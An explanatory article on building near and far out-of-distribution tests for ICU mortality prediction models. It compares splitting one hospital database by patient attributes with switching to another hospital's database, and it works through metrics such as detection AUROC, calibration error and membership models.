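# Near and far out-of-distribution tests in clinical prediction: splitting one hospital dataset by patient or admission attributes versus changing hospital database

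## Hospital records, prediction models and distribution shift

A clinical prediction model is a formula, fitted to the records of past patients, that estimates a new patient's probability of some outcome, such as death before discharge. The new patients may be older or sicker than the past ones, or their hospital may take measurements more often. Patients are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same population and recording process as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if either differs. Researchers usually simulate OOD patients, either by withholding part of one dataset (by convention a "near" OOD test) or by using a different hospital database (a "far" one).

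### What a hospital record holds

An electronic health record is the running file that hospital staff and machines keep on a patient. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2023) describes records from one Boston hospital, which include vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures, diagnosis codes, transfers between wards, and free-text notes. Hospitals collect almost all of these data for care or billing rather than research. Coders assign the diagnoses for billing, and staff order a blood test when they think the patient needs one, so the data are patchy and the gaps partly reflect clinical judgement.

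Most public research uses records from intensive care units (ICUs), partly because close monitoring makes these records dense. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. Deaths are also common enough to model. In MIMIC-IV, about 11.6% of ICU stays end with a death in hospital, compared with 2.1% of hospital admissions overall. Researchers also have few alternatives, because privacy rules make hospital data hard to release and most released datasets cover only the ICU, as *EHRSHOT* (2023) points out.

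The MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV databases both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cover overlapping years, so switching between them does not change the hospital. The eICU database comes from a remote-monitoring service that Philips sells to hospitals across the United States. The Boston hospital does not take part in that service (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*), so eICU and MIMIC are independent of each other. AmsterdamUMCdb comes from a Dutch university hospital.

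| Database | Hospitals | Years | Stays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (adults) | 1 | 2001–2012 | 53,423 | 38,597 |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.0) | 1 | 2008–2022 | 94,458 | 65,366 |
| eICU | 208 | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | 139,367 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb (version 1.0.2) | 1 | 2003–2016 | 23,106 | 20,109 |

The MIMIC-IV row follows the current documentation, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), but many published experiments used earlier versions that stop in 2019. *AmsterdamUMCdb* (Elbers, 2026) describes an enlarged version of the Amsterdam database, with about 78,000 admissions from 2003 to 2023. This version had a soft release at a datathon, and the final release is planned for 2026.

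These databases differ not only in size but also in their patients, treatment and how staff and machines record data, so switching databases changes all of these at once. Sauer, Dam and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets*, found that 83% of the Amsterdam patients were on mechanical ventilation, against 21% in eICU, and that 9.9% died in the ICU, against 5.5%. MIMIC-IV has about 1.1 heart-rate readings per patient per hour, while AmsterdamUMCdb has about 17.

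Privacy protection also limits which tests are possible. The MIMIC team shifts each patient's dates by a random offset, which preserves the intervals within that patient's record but hides the calendar year. MIMIC-IV provides only a three-year band, such as 2011–2013, so a researcher can test a model on later patients but cannot tell exactly when they were treated.

### Predicting death in hospital

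The standard task is to predict in-hospital mortality, meaning whether a patient will die before leaving the hospital, from the first 24 or 48 hours of data. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (Kallout, Lamer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,307 clinical studies that used open ICU databases and found that 878 had mortality as an outcome. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) made in-hospital mortality prediction one of four benchmark tasks on MIMIC-III, and *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani, 2019) set up a similar benchmark on eICU.

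Defining in-hospital death involves some choices. A patient who dies the day after discharge counts as a survivor, so *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) treats death within 30 days or a year of discharge as a separate task. The time window also determines which patients are included. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues required a stay of at least 48 hours and a known discharge status, which left 30,680 of their 73,718 patients. The minimum stay excludes people who died on the first day or recovered quickly. Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021), in *BEDS-Bench*, used data from the first 24 hours but excluded admissions shorter than 30 hours. The six-hour gap is meant to keep signs of an outcome already under way from leaking into the inputs.

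Many models need one fixed-length row per patient, but a patient's record contains series of measurements taken at irregular times. Researchers usually summarise each series. For a patient with heart rates of 88, 92, 110 and 104, the row would include a mean of 98.5, a minimum of 88, a maximum of 110 and a count of 4. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) adds the standard deviation and the skewness (how lopsided the values are), and computes all six statistics over seven windows: the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. Each vital sign therefore becomes 42 columns, while attributes such as age and sex need only one or a few columns each.

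The count reflects the staff and equipment as much as the patient. At the average rates above, 48 hours of care would produce about 53 heart-rate readings in MIMIC-IV and about 816 in Amsterdam, so two patients with identical heart rates would have very different rows.

Researchers mostly judge the resulting model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. On the first 24 hours of eICU data, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues measured 77.3% for APACHE (an established severity score), 80.0% for logistic regression and 83.7% for a recurrent neural network. The network's score is close to the median of 84% across the prediction studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed.

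AUROC concerns only the order of the patients. A model that doubled everyone's risk could keep a perfect AUROC and still mislead every doctor who read the numbers. Calibration error covers this second property. The analyst sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the difference in each bin between the actual deaths and the sum of the predicted risks, ignores the sign, adds up the bins and divides by the number of patients:

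ECE = (1/n) · Σ_k | Σ_{i in bin k} (y_i − ŷ_i) |

Here ECE is the expected calibration error, n is the number of patients, y_i is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i is the predicted risk. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and 12 of them die, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 40% and 30 die, the gaps between predicted and actual deaths are 2 and 10. The ECE is therefore 12/200, or 6%.

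### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for a patient's row and y for the outcome. Then p(x) describes how common each kind of patient is, p(y) is the overall death rate, and p(y given x) is the risk of death for a patient with a particular row. The joint distribution of patients and outcomes splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x) = p(y) · p(x given y)

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution p(x, y) differs between the training data and the patients on whom the model is used. The three standard kinds differ in which factor of p(x, y) changes and which stays fixed.

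**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y given x). Avati and colleagues mention the rising share of women among patients of the US Veterans Affairs health system. If there are more women but a woman with a given set of measurements has the same risk as before, the shift is purely covariate. A model that predicted the right risk for every set of measurements would remain correct, but real models are least reliable for kinds of patients that were rare in training, and a covariate shift can make those patients common.

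**Label shift** changes p(y) and leaves p(x given y) alone: the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* reports sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 31.8% of MIMIC-III stays and 14.2% of stays at a university hospital in Utrecht. Suppose for the moment that nothing else differed. Bayes' rule then multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by the ratio of the two background odds, (0.142/0.858) / (0.318/0.682), or about 0.35. A patient with a correct 50% risk in Boston would have a risk of about 26% in Utrecht. The Boston model would overstate the danger for everyone, yet its AUROC would not move, since septic and non-septic patients would each keep the same spread of scores. (In reality the Utrecht patients also differed in age, ventilation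 and mortality, so this was not a pure label shift.)

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y given x). For example, a patient admitted during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the hospital is short of staff and equipment, may well face a higher risk of death than a patient with identical first-day measurements admitted in an ordinary month. Reweighting the data from earlier patients will not reveal this difference.

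Real shifts usually combine several types of shift. Avati and colleagues describe how the pandemic changed who came to hospital, which treatments they received and how the hospital ran. The distinction between types still matters because a method that examines only x cannot detect a pure concept shift, which leaves the distribution of x unchanged.

### Generalisation and detection

Generalisation and detection are easy to confuse. Generalisation is whether the model still predicts well for new patients, which can be measured only once their outcomes are known, such as whether they died. Detection is whether a method can tell, from a patient's row of data alone, that the patient comes from somewhere new. Detection needs no outcomes, so a hospital could in principle run it before showing a doctor any prediction.

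A detector assigns each patient a novelty score, f(x). The score might be the distance to the most similar training patients, or the prediction model's uncertainty. The hospital sets a threshold, λ, and treats every patient with f(x) ≥ λ as OOD. Detection AUROC, which does not depend on λ, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD patient gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ID patient.

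A small case can be worked by hand. Let three ID patients have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and three OOD patients 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an OOD patient with an ID patient. The OOD patient at 0.2 outscores one ID patient, and those at 0.6 and 0.9 outscore all three. That makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 wins out of nine, a detection AUROC of 78%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

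A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches two of the three OOD patients and flags no ID patients. Catching the third means lowering the threshold to 0.2, which also flags two of the three ID patients. The false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity, often written FPR@95, is the share of ID patients flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD patients. With only three OOD patients, reaching 95% means catching all three, so the FPR@95 here is 67%.

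The mortality results of Avati and colleagues show that a novelty score can fail to detect a new patient group on which a model performs poorly, and can detect one on which it performs well. They trained models on one group and tested them on another, using MIMIC-III and a database from a Chinese children's hospital. The novelty score was the model's uncertainty in its prediction. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for held-out patients from the training group and the second is for the new group.

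| Training group → new group | Model | Prediction AUROC | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men → women | Random forest | 81.4% → 82.3% | 16.2% → 16.0% | 49.2% |
| Aged 15–50 → aged 50–60 | Random forest | 78.4% → 79.0% | 11.9% → 18.5% | 78.2% |
| Newborns → adults | Random forest | 75.9% → 54.0% | 0.8% → 23.9% | 91.4% |
| Adults → children in China | Logistic regression | 70.6% → 45.9% | 20.1% → 11.4% | 22.9% |

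The random forest (an average over many decision trees) did not distinguish women from men, but it predicted equally well for both, so it is unclear what purpose a warning would have served. Newborns and adults are the kind of case detectors are designed for, since predictions collapsed and the novelty scores rose. The logistic regression ranked deaths among the Chinese children worse than chance, yet its uncertainty was mostly lower for them than for the adults it was trained on, which is a dangerous combination. Its calibration error fell in the same test, so better calibration does not guarantee good ranking. The opposite happened with the 50-to-60-year-olds. The model ranked them as well as it ranked younger patients, but its stated risks were clearly less accurate, so the detector's signal might look like a false alarm if only ranking were measured.

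## What "near" and "far" mean and how each test is built

"Near" and "far" come from image recognition, where they describe how closely new images resemble the training images. Researchers had to change the definition for hospital records, where "near" now refers to how a test is built rather than how different the new patients are.

### Origin in image recognition

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers test an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by showing it images from other classes, and its score depends heavily on which classes they pick. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) called this choice subjective and distinguished near-OOD tests, where the new images are meaningfully similar to the training images, from far-OOD tests, where the two are unrelated. They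 thought near cases were more common in practice, because a system that detects disease often receives data from patients with unusual combinations of conditions but seldom from a completely broken sensor.

They used three public image collections. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, from insects to household devices, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

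| Training images | New images | Label | Detection AUROC of their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near and far | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Far | 99.5% |

The middle row mixes near and far examples because CIFAR-100 includes leopards, which look like the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and oak trees, which don't look like anything in CIFAR-10. The first two rows use the same pair of collections but are different tests because the model is trained on a different collection in each. Similarly, training on old patients and testing on young ones is a different test from the reverse.

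Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, based nearness on the meaning of the classes and cited detection difficulty as evidence. The best existing detectors reached about 99% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN but only about 85% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. They then raised the second figure to 96% by starting from a large pre-trained network. The images were as similar as before, so difficulty is a poor way to define "near", although the health-record convention uses roughly that definition.

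Fort and colleagues also required the OOD images to come from classes absent from training. Later authors have used looser definitions. Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describe the near category of OpenOOD, a widely used set of image benchmarks, as images that are semantically or visually closer to the training classes. Researchers agree on the near label for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 but give different reasons for it. *FlowCon* (2024) uses the label because it holds that the images' appearance changes while the classes do not, and it attributes the mixed status of the reverse test to shared classes. Winkens and colleagues, however, state that the two datasets have no class in common.

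### From new classes to new patients

A mortality model has only two classes, died and survived, so it can't be tested on an unseen class as an image model can. For this reason, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, withheld groups of patients instead. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, had done the same on MIMIC-III a few months earlier. They removed one group from the training data and checked whether the model was less certain about that group than about ordinary test patients. Each group represented a change that a hospital could face. Patients with a particular diagnosis represented a disease new to the ward, an ethnic group or sex represented people missing from the training data, and elective or emergency admissions represented a change in who gets referred to intensive care.

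Azizmalayeri and colleagues later used the terms "near" and "far" for such tests, calling the withheld part of a database near-OOD and patients from a different database far-OOD. Their stated reason is that patients from another database appear easier to detect, and they cite Winkens and Fort for the terms. The attributes used to choose the withheld patients were age, sex and ethnicity in eICU, and age, sex, admission type and first care unit in MIMIC-IV.

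In this version the outcome classes stay the same, but the mix of patients changes, and so may the way staff and machines record their data. Ulmer and colleagues therefore count patients as OOD whenever the distribution of their inputs, p(x), differs from that of the training data, whether or not p(y given x) also differs.

These labels are assigned without measuring the distance between datasets, which produces some odd results. Training on some of eICU's 208 hospitals and testing on the others would be a near-OOD test because all the data come from one database. Training on MIMIC-III and testing on MIMIC-IV would strictly be a far-OOD test, even though both databases come from the same hospital.

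Azizmalayeri and colleagues also built an artificial series, following Ulmer and colleagues. They multiplied one feature of the ID patients by 10, 100 or 1,000 and repeated this 100 times per factor with different features. They write that raising the factor seems to turn near-OOD patients gradually into far-OOD ones. But only one feature changes at a time, and the size of the change depends on its starting value. At factor 10, a raw heart rate of 85 becomes 850, which no patient has. A zero remains zero at any factor, and if the multiplication comes after standardisation, a value close to the average barely changes at factor 10. Data from a second hospital typically differ in many features at once, often by modest amounts, so there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble any stage of this series.

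### How other definitions would label a second hospital

Medical-imaging researchers have stayed closer to the original idea of new classes. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, assembled 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans and added a third category, covariate-shifted ID, to near-OOD and far-OOD. In covariate-shifted ID, the classes stay the same but the images look different, as in tissue slides from another scanner or frames of the same operation with smoke in the picture. Slides of other cancer types are near-OOD, and cells from a different medical application, such as cervical screening, are far-OOD.

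Applied strictly, this rule would count a switch from X-rays to CT scans as only a covariate shift, because the diagnoses stay the same, yet a classifier trained on X-rays would probably do badly on CT scans. Gutbrod and colleagues take this example from a review by Hong and colleagues. To handle such cases, *OpenMIBOOD* moves a dataset into the near category if its context differs enough that unreliable classification can reasonably be expected. For a model trained on MRI brain scans, CT scans of the same people are near-OOD. This change is sensible, but it makes the category depend partly on how well the model is expected to perform.

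*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) uses near-OOD for classes withheld from the same dataset and far-OOD for a change of imaging modality across datasets. As in the health-record convention, the near-OOD patients come from the same source as the training data, but the paper withholds a class, such as diseased tissue when the model has trained on healthy tissue. An attribute split withholds a group of patients, such as women or 60-year-olds, and both outcomes still occur on each side of the split.

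A second hospital that records the same two outcomes is a good test of these definitions. The right-hand column applies each one literally.

| Source | What makes a test near | A second hospital with the same outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues | New classes that resemble the training classes | Not OOD, because there are no new classes |
| Winkens and colleagues | Meaningful similarity to the training data | Near if its patients resemble the first hospital's |
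| *FlowCon* | Different appearance, same classes | Near |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | New but related classes, or a context in which they expect the model to fail | Covariate-shifted ID, or near if the differences are large |
| Abdi and colleagues | Classes withheld from the same dataset | Neither near nor far if the type of data is the same |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | The withheld part of the same database | Far |

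Gutbrod and colleagues excluded two of the eight surgical videos in one of their datasets because those two came from other hospitals, and they wanted to avoid an unintended covariate shift.

The disagreement can mislead readers who use results from another field. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that far-OOD detection is almost solved but near-OOD detection is not. An imaging researcher who would call a second hospital near-OOD could conclude that detectors fail to detect a change of hospital, which is the opposite of the reported result.

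### Building a near-OOD test from MIMIC-IV

Azizmalayeri and colleagues, for example, split patients by first care unit, meaning the intensive care unit that a patient entered first. They included 18,180 adults who stayed at least 48 hours, had a known discharge status and had no missing values in the chosen variables. They used patients who started in the cardiac vascular unit as the ID group and withheld patients from every other unit as the OOD group.

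Suppose that 4,000 of these patients started in the cardiac unit. The researcher withholds the other 14,180 from training and divides the 4,000 at random into training, validation and test sets. Ulmer and colleagues used 70%, 15% and 15%, which here would give 2,800, 600 and 600 patients. The researcher uses the validation set to choose the model's settings, and the test set to compare unseen ID patients with the withheld patients. Without the test set, the researcher would be comparing the withheld patients with patients used to train the model, and a detector could score well simply by recognising its training data.

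Dividing patients is safer than dividing stays. The MIMIC-III cohort of Ulmer and colleagues had 21,139 stays from 18,094 patients, so a random division of stays could put the same person in both the training and test sets. A returning patient could also start one stay in the cardiac unit and another elsewhere, which would put them in both the ID and OOD groups.

Most models need features on a common scale, so the researcher standardises each one:

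z = (x − m) / s

Here m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and both should come from the 2,800 training patients alone. If those patients' heart rates have a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 10, a withheld patient with a heart rate of 104 gets z = 2, which is unusual. If the researcher computes m and s from all 18,180 patients and gets 90 and 15, the same patient gets z = 0.93 and looks ordinary. Standardising each group by its own mean would be worse because it would erase every difference in averages between the groups.

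Ulmer and colleagues filled in missing values with the feature's mean. When that mean comes from the training set, each missing value becomes z = 0, so a patient with many missing values can look more typical than one with complete records. Azizmalayeri and colleagues dropped such patients, which avoids this problem but excludes people whom staff measured less often.

A less obvious decision is whether to keep the splitting attribute as an input. Azizmalayeri and colleagues list first care unit as an input for MIMIC-IV. Every training patient in this split has the same value for it and every withheld patient has a different one, so a detector could separate the two groups perfectly using this column alone. The best detector in their benchmark reached about 80%. The column can also disturb the prediction model. If each unit has its own column of zeros and ones, the columns for the non-cardiac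 units contain only zeros during training, so a neural network cannot learn useful weights for them. When a withheld patient has a 1 in such a column, a weight more or less left over from random initialisation affects the prediction.

Removing the column used to split the data makes the test harder and usually more informative, because the detector must then work from the measurements. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* when they tested whether detectors could flag patients on a ventilator using inputs that didn't directly record ventilation. They also describe keeping the column to check whether a detector's explanations make sense. A researcher splits the data on one feature, leaves that feature in, and uses SHAP, a method that divides a score among the inputs, to see whether the detector relied on it. This doesn't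 test whether the detector would flag new patients in a hospital.

The last step is to score the 600 ID test patients and the 14,180 withheld patients and compute the detection AUROC. The unequal group sizes do not bias the AUROC, since it compares one random patient from each group. The researcher can also run the mortality model on both groups to check whether its predictions get worse. A single random division may give a good result by chance, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues averaged their main results over five runs. *OpenMIBOOD* also reserves part of the OOD data for tuning the detectors, which the health-record tests here do not do. This tuning improves a detector's results, but a hospital does not usually have examples of the patients it has yet to see.

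### Patients already excluded and patients withheld on purpose

The cardiac split creates an OOD group by withholding patients who could have been used for training. Zadorozhny and colleagues point to another source, the patients whom a study's inclusion rules already exclude. For example, Ulmer and colleagues limited their cohort to adults and used the excluded MIMIC-III newborns as one of their OOD groups.

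Testing on excluded patients takes less work than withholding groups from the cohort. The researcher trains one detector on the cohort and scores every excluded group with it, whereas each withheld group requires a new detector and shrinks the training data. Excluded patients are also realistic in one respect, because a deployed model may well receive patients from outside its intended population. However, the study's exclusion rules determine how many of these patients are available, and Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend withholding groups when there are too few.

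They applied this to a model that predicts whether patients discharged from the intensive care unit in Amsterdam will be readmitted to intensive care or die. Its cohort consisted of patients on their last day in the unit, so the same patients several days earlier and patients who died there could each serve as an OOD group. Days left to discharge can change during a stay, unlike the attributes Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose.

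### Building a far-OOD test

A far-OOD test follows the same steps, except that the researcher trains on one database and takes the OOD patients from another. The researcher also has to match the columns of the two databases. Azizmalayeri and colleagues kept only the variables present in both eICU and MIMIC-IV. These were nine series of measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and glucose, plus age and sex. Without this restriction, their eICU list had 19 variables, including height, weight and scores for the level of consciousness, and their MIMIC-IV list had 13.

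Near-OOD and far-OOD tests on eICU therefore use different variables as well as different patients. Detectors do better on the far test even though it has fewer variables, so the missing variables cannot explain their success. The missing variables do make the exact size of the gap between the two scores harder to interpret.

Mismatched units are a more basic danger. If one database stored temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, a normal reading would be about 37 in one and 98.6 in the other. Almost any distance-based detector would then separate the databases, whether or not the patients differed.

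### Measuring the distance

Several methods replace the labels with a number. Ulmer and colleagues reported, for each withheld group, the percentage of features that differed significantly from the rest of the training set. They used Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two groups without assuming equal variances:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The subscripts refer to the two groups, m and s are the mean and standard deviation as before, and n is the number of patients. Newborns had the highest percentage of differing features.

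The method is quick, but its result depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the difference. Suppose mean heart rate differs by one beat per minute and the standard deviation is 15 in both groups. With 200 patients in each group, t is about 0.7, which is not significant, but with 5,000 in each it is about 3.3, which is significant even though the difference between the groups is the same. The method also double counts, because Ulmer and colleagues derived their 588 features from just 14 variables, so a shift in one vital sign may shift dozens of features. And since it tests one feature at a time, it cannot detect new combinations of familiar values, which Ulmer and colleagues regard as the typical form of a change in patients.

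Training a classifier to tell the two groups apart avoids most of these problems. If it separates held-out patients no better than chance, the groups are similar in every respect that the classifier can use. Clinical epidemiologists used a version of this method years before the term "near-OOD" was applied to patients. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) call it a membership model. It is a logistic regression that predicts whether a person belongs to the training sample or the new sample, and its inputs include the outcome and all the original model's predictors. They measure how well it separates the samples with the c-statistic, which equals AUROC for a binary outcome.

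Their example was a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They trained it on primary-care patients and tested it on three other samples.

| Sample | Setting | Patients | With thrombosis | Membership AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Primary care | 1,295 | 22% | n/a |
| Validation 1 | Primary care | 791 | 16% | 56% |
| Validation 2 | Primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 71% |
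| Validation 3 | Secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 68% |

Validation 1 was a separate dataset, but its patients were hard to distinguish from the training patients. Debray and colleagues conclude that good performance there mostly shows that the model's results can be reproduced in similar people, and is little evidence of whether the model carries over to different ones. Although Validation 3 came from another level of care, by this measure it was no further from the training sample than Validation 2.

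Their second measure uses the model's linear predictor, which is the weighted sum of a patient's inputs before the model converts it into a probability. A higher average in the new sample means the patients there have higher predicted risk, and a larger standard deviation means they are more varied. Patients whose risks are far apart are easier to rank, so a model's prediction AUROC can rise in a new hospital simply because the patients there differ more from one another. The linear predictor varied more in Validations 2 and 3 than in the training sample.

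The membership model is now part of ordinary validation practice. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* uses it to compare training and validation samples, and the guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* repeats Debray's advice to quantify how related the samples are. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* interprets the membership model's score together with the prediction model's score. If both are high, the new patients differ from the training patients and the prediction model still ranks them well.

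A membership model would also help to interpret attribute splits. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that their detectors may have done poorly on near-OOD patients because the groups overlap. A membership model could check this because it is trained on both groups. If it also reached only 55%, overlap would be the likely explanation, whereas 95% would mean that the detectors were missing a real difference. For a fair comparison, the model should not receive the outcome, which detectors are not given, and it should be flexible enough to pick up unusual combinations of features.

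The confusion log probability of Winkens and colleagues rests on much the same idea. They train five image classifiers on the ID and OOD images together, using the classes of both, and then measure how much probability the classifiers give to ID classes when shown held-out OOD images:

CLP = log[ (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_{k in ID classes} c_k(x_i) ]

Here n is the number of held-out OOD images and c_k(x_i) is the average probability that the classifiers assign to class k for image i. A score closer to zero means that the classifiers confuse the OOD images with ID classes more, so the images count as nearer. With CIFAR-10 as the ID collection, leopards score −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithm is natural, the classifiers assigned about 15% of the probability to ID classes for leopard images and 0.5% for oak tree images.

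For patients, both groups have the same outcomes, so the obvious way to adapt the CLP is to use just two classes, ID and OOD. The score would then depend on the relative size of the groups. In the cardiac example, 22% of the patients are ID, so a classifier that could not tell the groups apart would give each withheld patient a 22% chance of being ID, and the CLP would be about −1.5. With equal groups, it would be about −0.7. AUROC does not depend on group size, so the membership model's score is easier to compare across splits.

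All of these methods compare rows of data, which reflect recording habits as well as illness. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted MIMIC-III and eICU in the same feature space, the two barely overlapped, although both contain adults in American intensive care. A difference in the number of heart-rate readings could produce such a gap. The Boston and Amsterdam databases differ so much in this number that a membership model could separate the two hospitals almost perfectly even if they treated identical patients.

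## The case for splitting one dataset by fixed attributes

Splitting one hospital's dataset by a patient attribute largely avoids differences in how hospitals record data, because the same institution treated and recorded both groups. A classifier comparing two hospitals could tell them apart by how often staff record heart rates, and so learn little about their patients. The researchers who developed these tests for intensive care also had a more practical reason: a model's future patients may well differ from its training patients in attributes such as age or ethnicity.

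### Patients missing from the training data

In *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) pointed out that medical research often underrepresents minorities, while doctors apply the resulting models to everyone. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later gave a similar example about age: a model developed mostly on young people might not be fully reliable for the elderly. A hospital using such a model will almost certainly apply it to elderly patients eventually, even if its equipment and software never change. Cinà co-authored both of these papers and the later ones by Meijerink and Ulmer, so the four form a single line of work.

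Overall test results can hide a model's errors on a small group of patients. Asian patients account for 492 of the 21,139 stays in the MIMIC-III cohort that Meijerink and colleagues used, or about 2%. If a model overstated the risk by 10 percentage points for all of them, the average error across the cohort would rise by about 0.2 points.

Staff may also be slow to notice a gradual change in which patients arrive, whereas a hospital knows when it has bought a model trained elsewhere. Ulmer and colleagues argue that staff would have to treat several unfamiliar patients before they realised that the model was getting worse, and that its wrong predictions could do harm in the meantime. On this view, detectors are most useful for patients who look ordinary to the people treating them, but detectors are also weakest for these patients. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for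 reliable medical AI*, found that current methods catch obvious cases but struggle with subtler shifts. In the thesis's two applications, comparing the quality of ICUs and predicting falls, predictions were worse for OOD patients.

This explains why researchers would want a test with realistic patients instead of corrupted data, though it doesn't show that every subtle shift is harmful. Avati and colleagues dispute whether a group should count as OOD if the model still predicts well for it. Ulmer and colleagues argue that robustness to artificial changes doesn't guarantee robustness in a hospital, where new patients usually bring new combinations of values. For example, an older patient who takes beta blockers may bleed heavily without the fast heart rate that a model has learned to associate with bleeding. Withholding older patients from training might put such a patient in the test set,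 which multiplying one feature by 10 wouldn't do.

### Why use fixed attributes?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues prefer splits by time-independent variables because, they say, these emulate the shifts that may occur in practice better than splits by time-dependent variables do. They give no data or further argument for this, so the supporting reasons below are a reconstruction.

When a patient arrives, staff know the patient's age, sex and type of admission, but not the drug doses the patient will receive over the next two days. If a hospital starts to receive different patients, a detector could therefore use age, sex and admission type to warn about them before anyone has treated them.

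A fixed attribute such as age at admission also puts each stay entirely on one side of the split. Ventilation can change during a stay. If a patient goes on a ventilator 30 hours into the 48-hour window, the first 30 hours belong in one group and the last 18 in the other, but the patient has only one row of data, and its averages mix the two periods. A researcher splitting by ventilation would need an extra rule, such as counting anyone who was ever on a ventilator as ventilated, and the results would depend on that rule.

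Treatment does not alter a fixed attribute. Doctors give high doses of drugs that raise blood pressure to patients whose blood pressure has collapsed, so a split by dose would largely be a split by severity. It would also depend on doctors' habits. If they started the drug earlier because of a new guideline, some patients would change groups without being any sicker.

Finally, an attribute split keeps the hospital and its recording system the same on both sides, so they cannot explain a difference in the results. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) recommends holding the patient mix constant while the hospital changes, when the aim is to learn how a model will perform at its original hospital. This means reweighting the patients from a second hospital until their characteristics match those of the training population. If the model still does worse, the measured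 differences in patient mix are unlikely to be the cause.

Most of these reasons show only that a split by fixed attributes is a cleaner experiment with results that are easier to interpret, which is a weaker claim than the one Azizmalayeri and colleagues make. A clean experiment can still be unrealistic. For example, a new treatment guideline may change drug doses across a hospital within weeks while the same kinds of patients keep arriving, and no split by age or sex imitates that. Only the point about arrival bears directly on realism, and it covers only changes in which patients arrive.

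### What each attribute imitates

An age split imitates what happens when a population ages, or when a hospital builds a model on one age group and uses it on another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on patients over 70 and withheld everyone else, which is the reverse of their own example about the young and the elderly. The weakness of this split is its sharp cut-off, because patients aged 69 and 71 may be nearly identical, but only the 69-year-old counts as OOD.

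In practice, an age group is also more likely to be rare in the training data than absent. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), for example, only 14 of the 950 training participants in CAUEEG, a collection of brain-activity recordings, were under 50, but novelty scores showed no clear trend by age. Either the detectors failed to flag the underrepresented group or age made little difference to these recordings.

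Newborns are the extreme case of an age split, and researchers still use them. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a mortality model trained on 40,406 MIMIC-III admissions and tested on 5,357 newborn admissions. The death rate was 8.4% in the training data and 1.1% among the newborns. Testing on newborns is a reasonable way to check that a detector works at all, but it poorly represents the shifts staff would miss, because they would notice that the patients were newborns. Ruhe and colleagues replaced age and weight with averages from the training data so that these features wouldn't identify the newborns, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) does the same.

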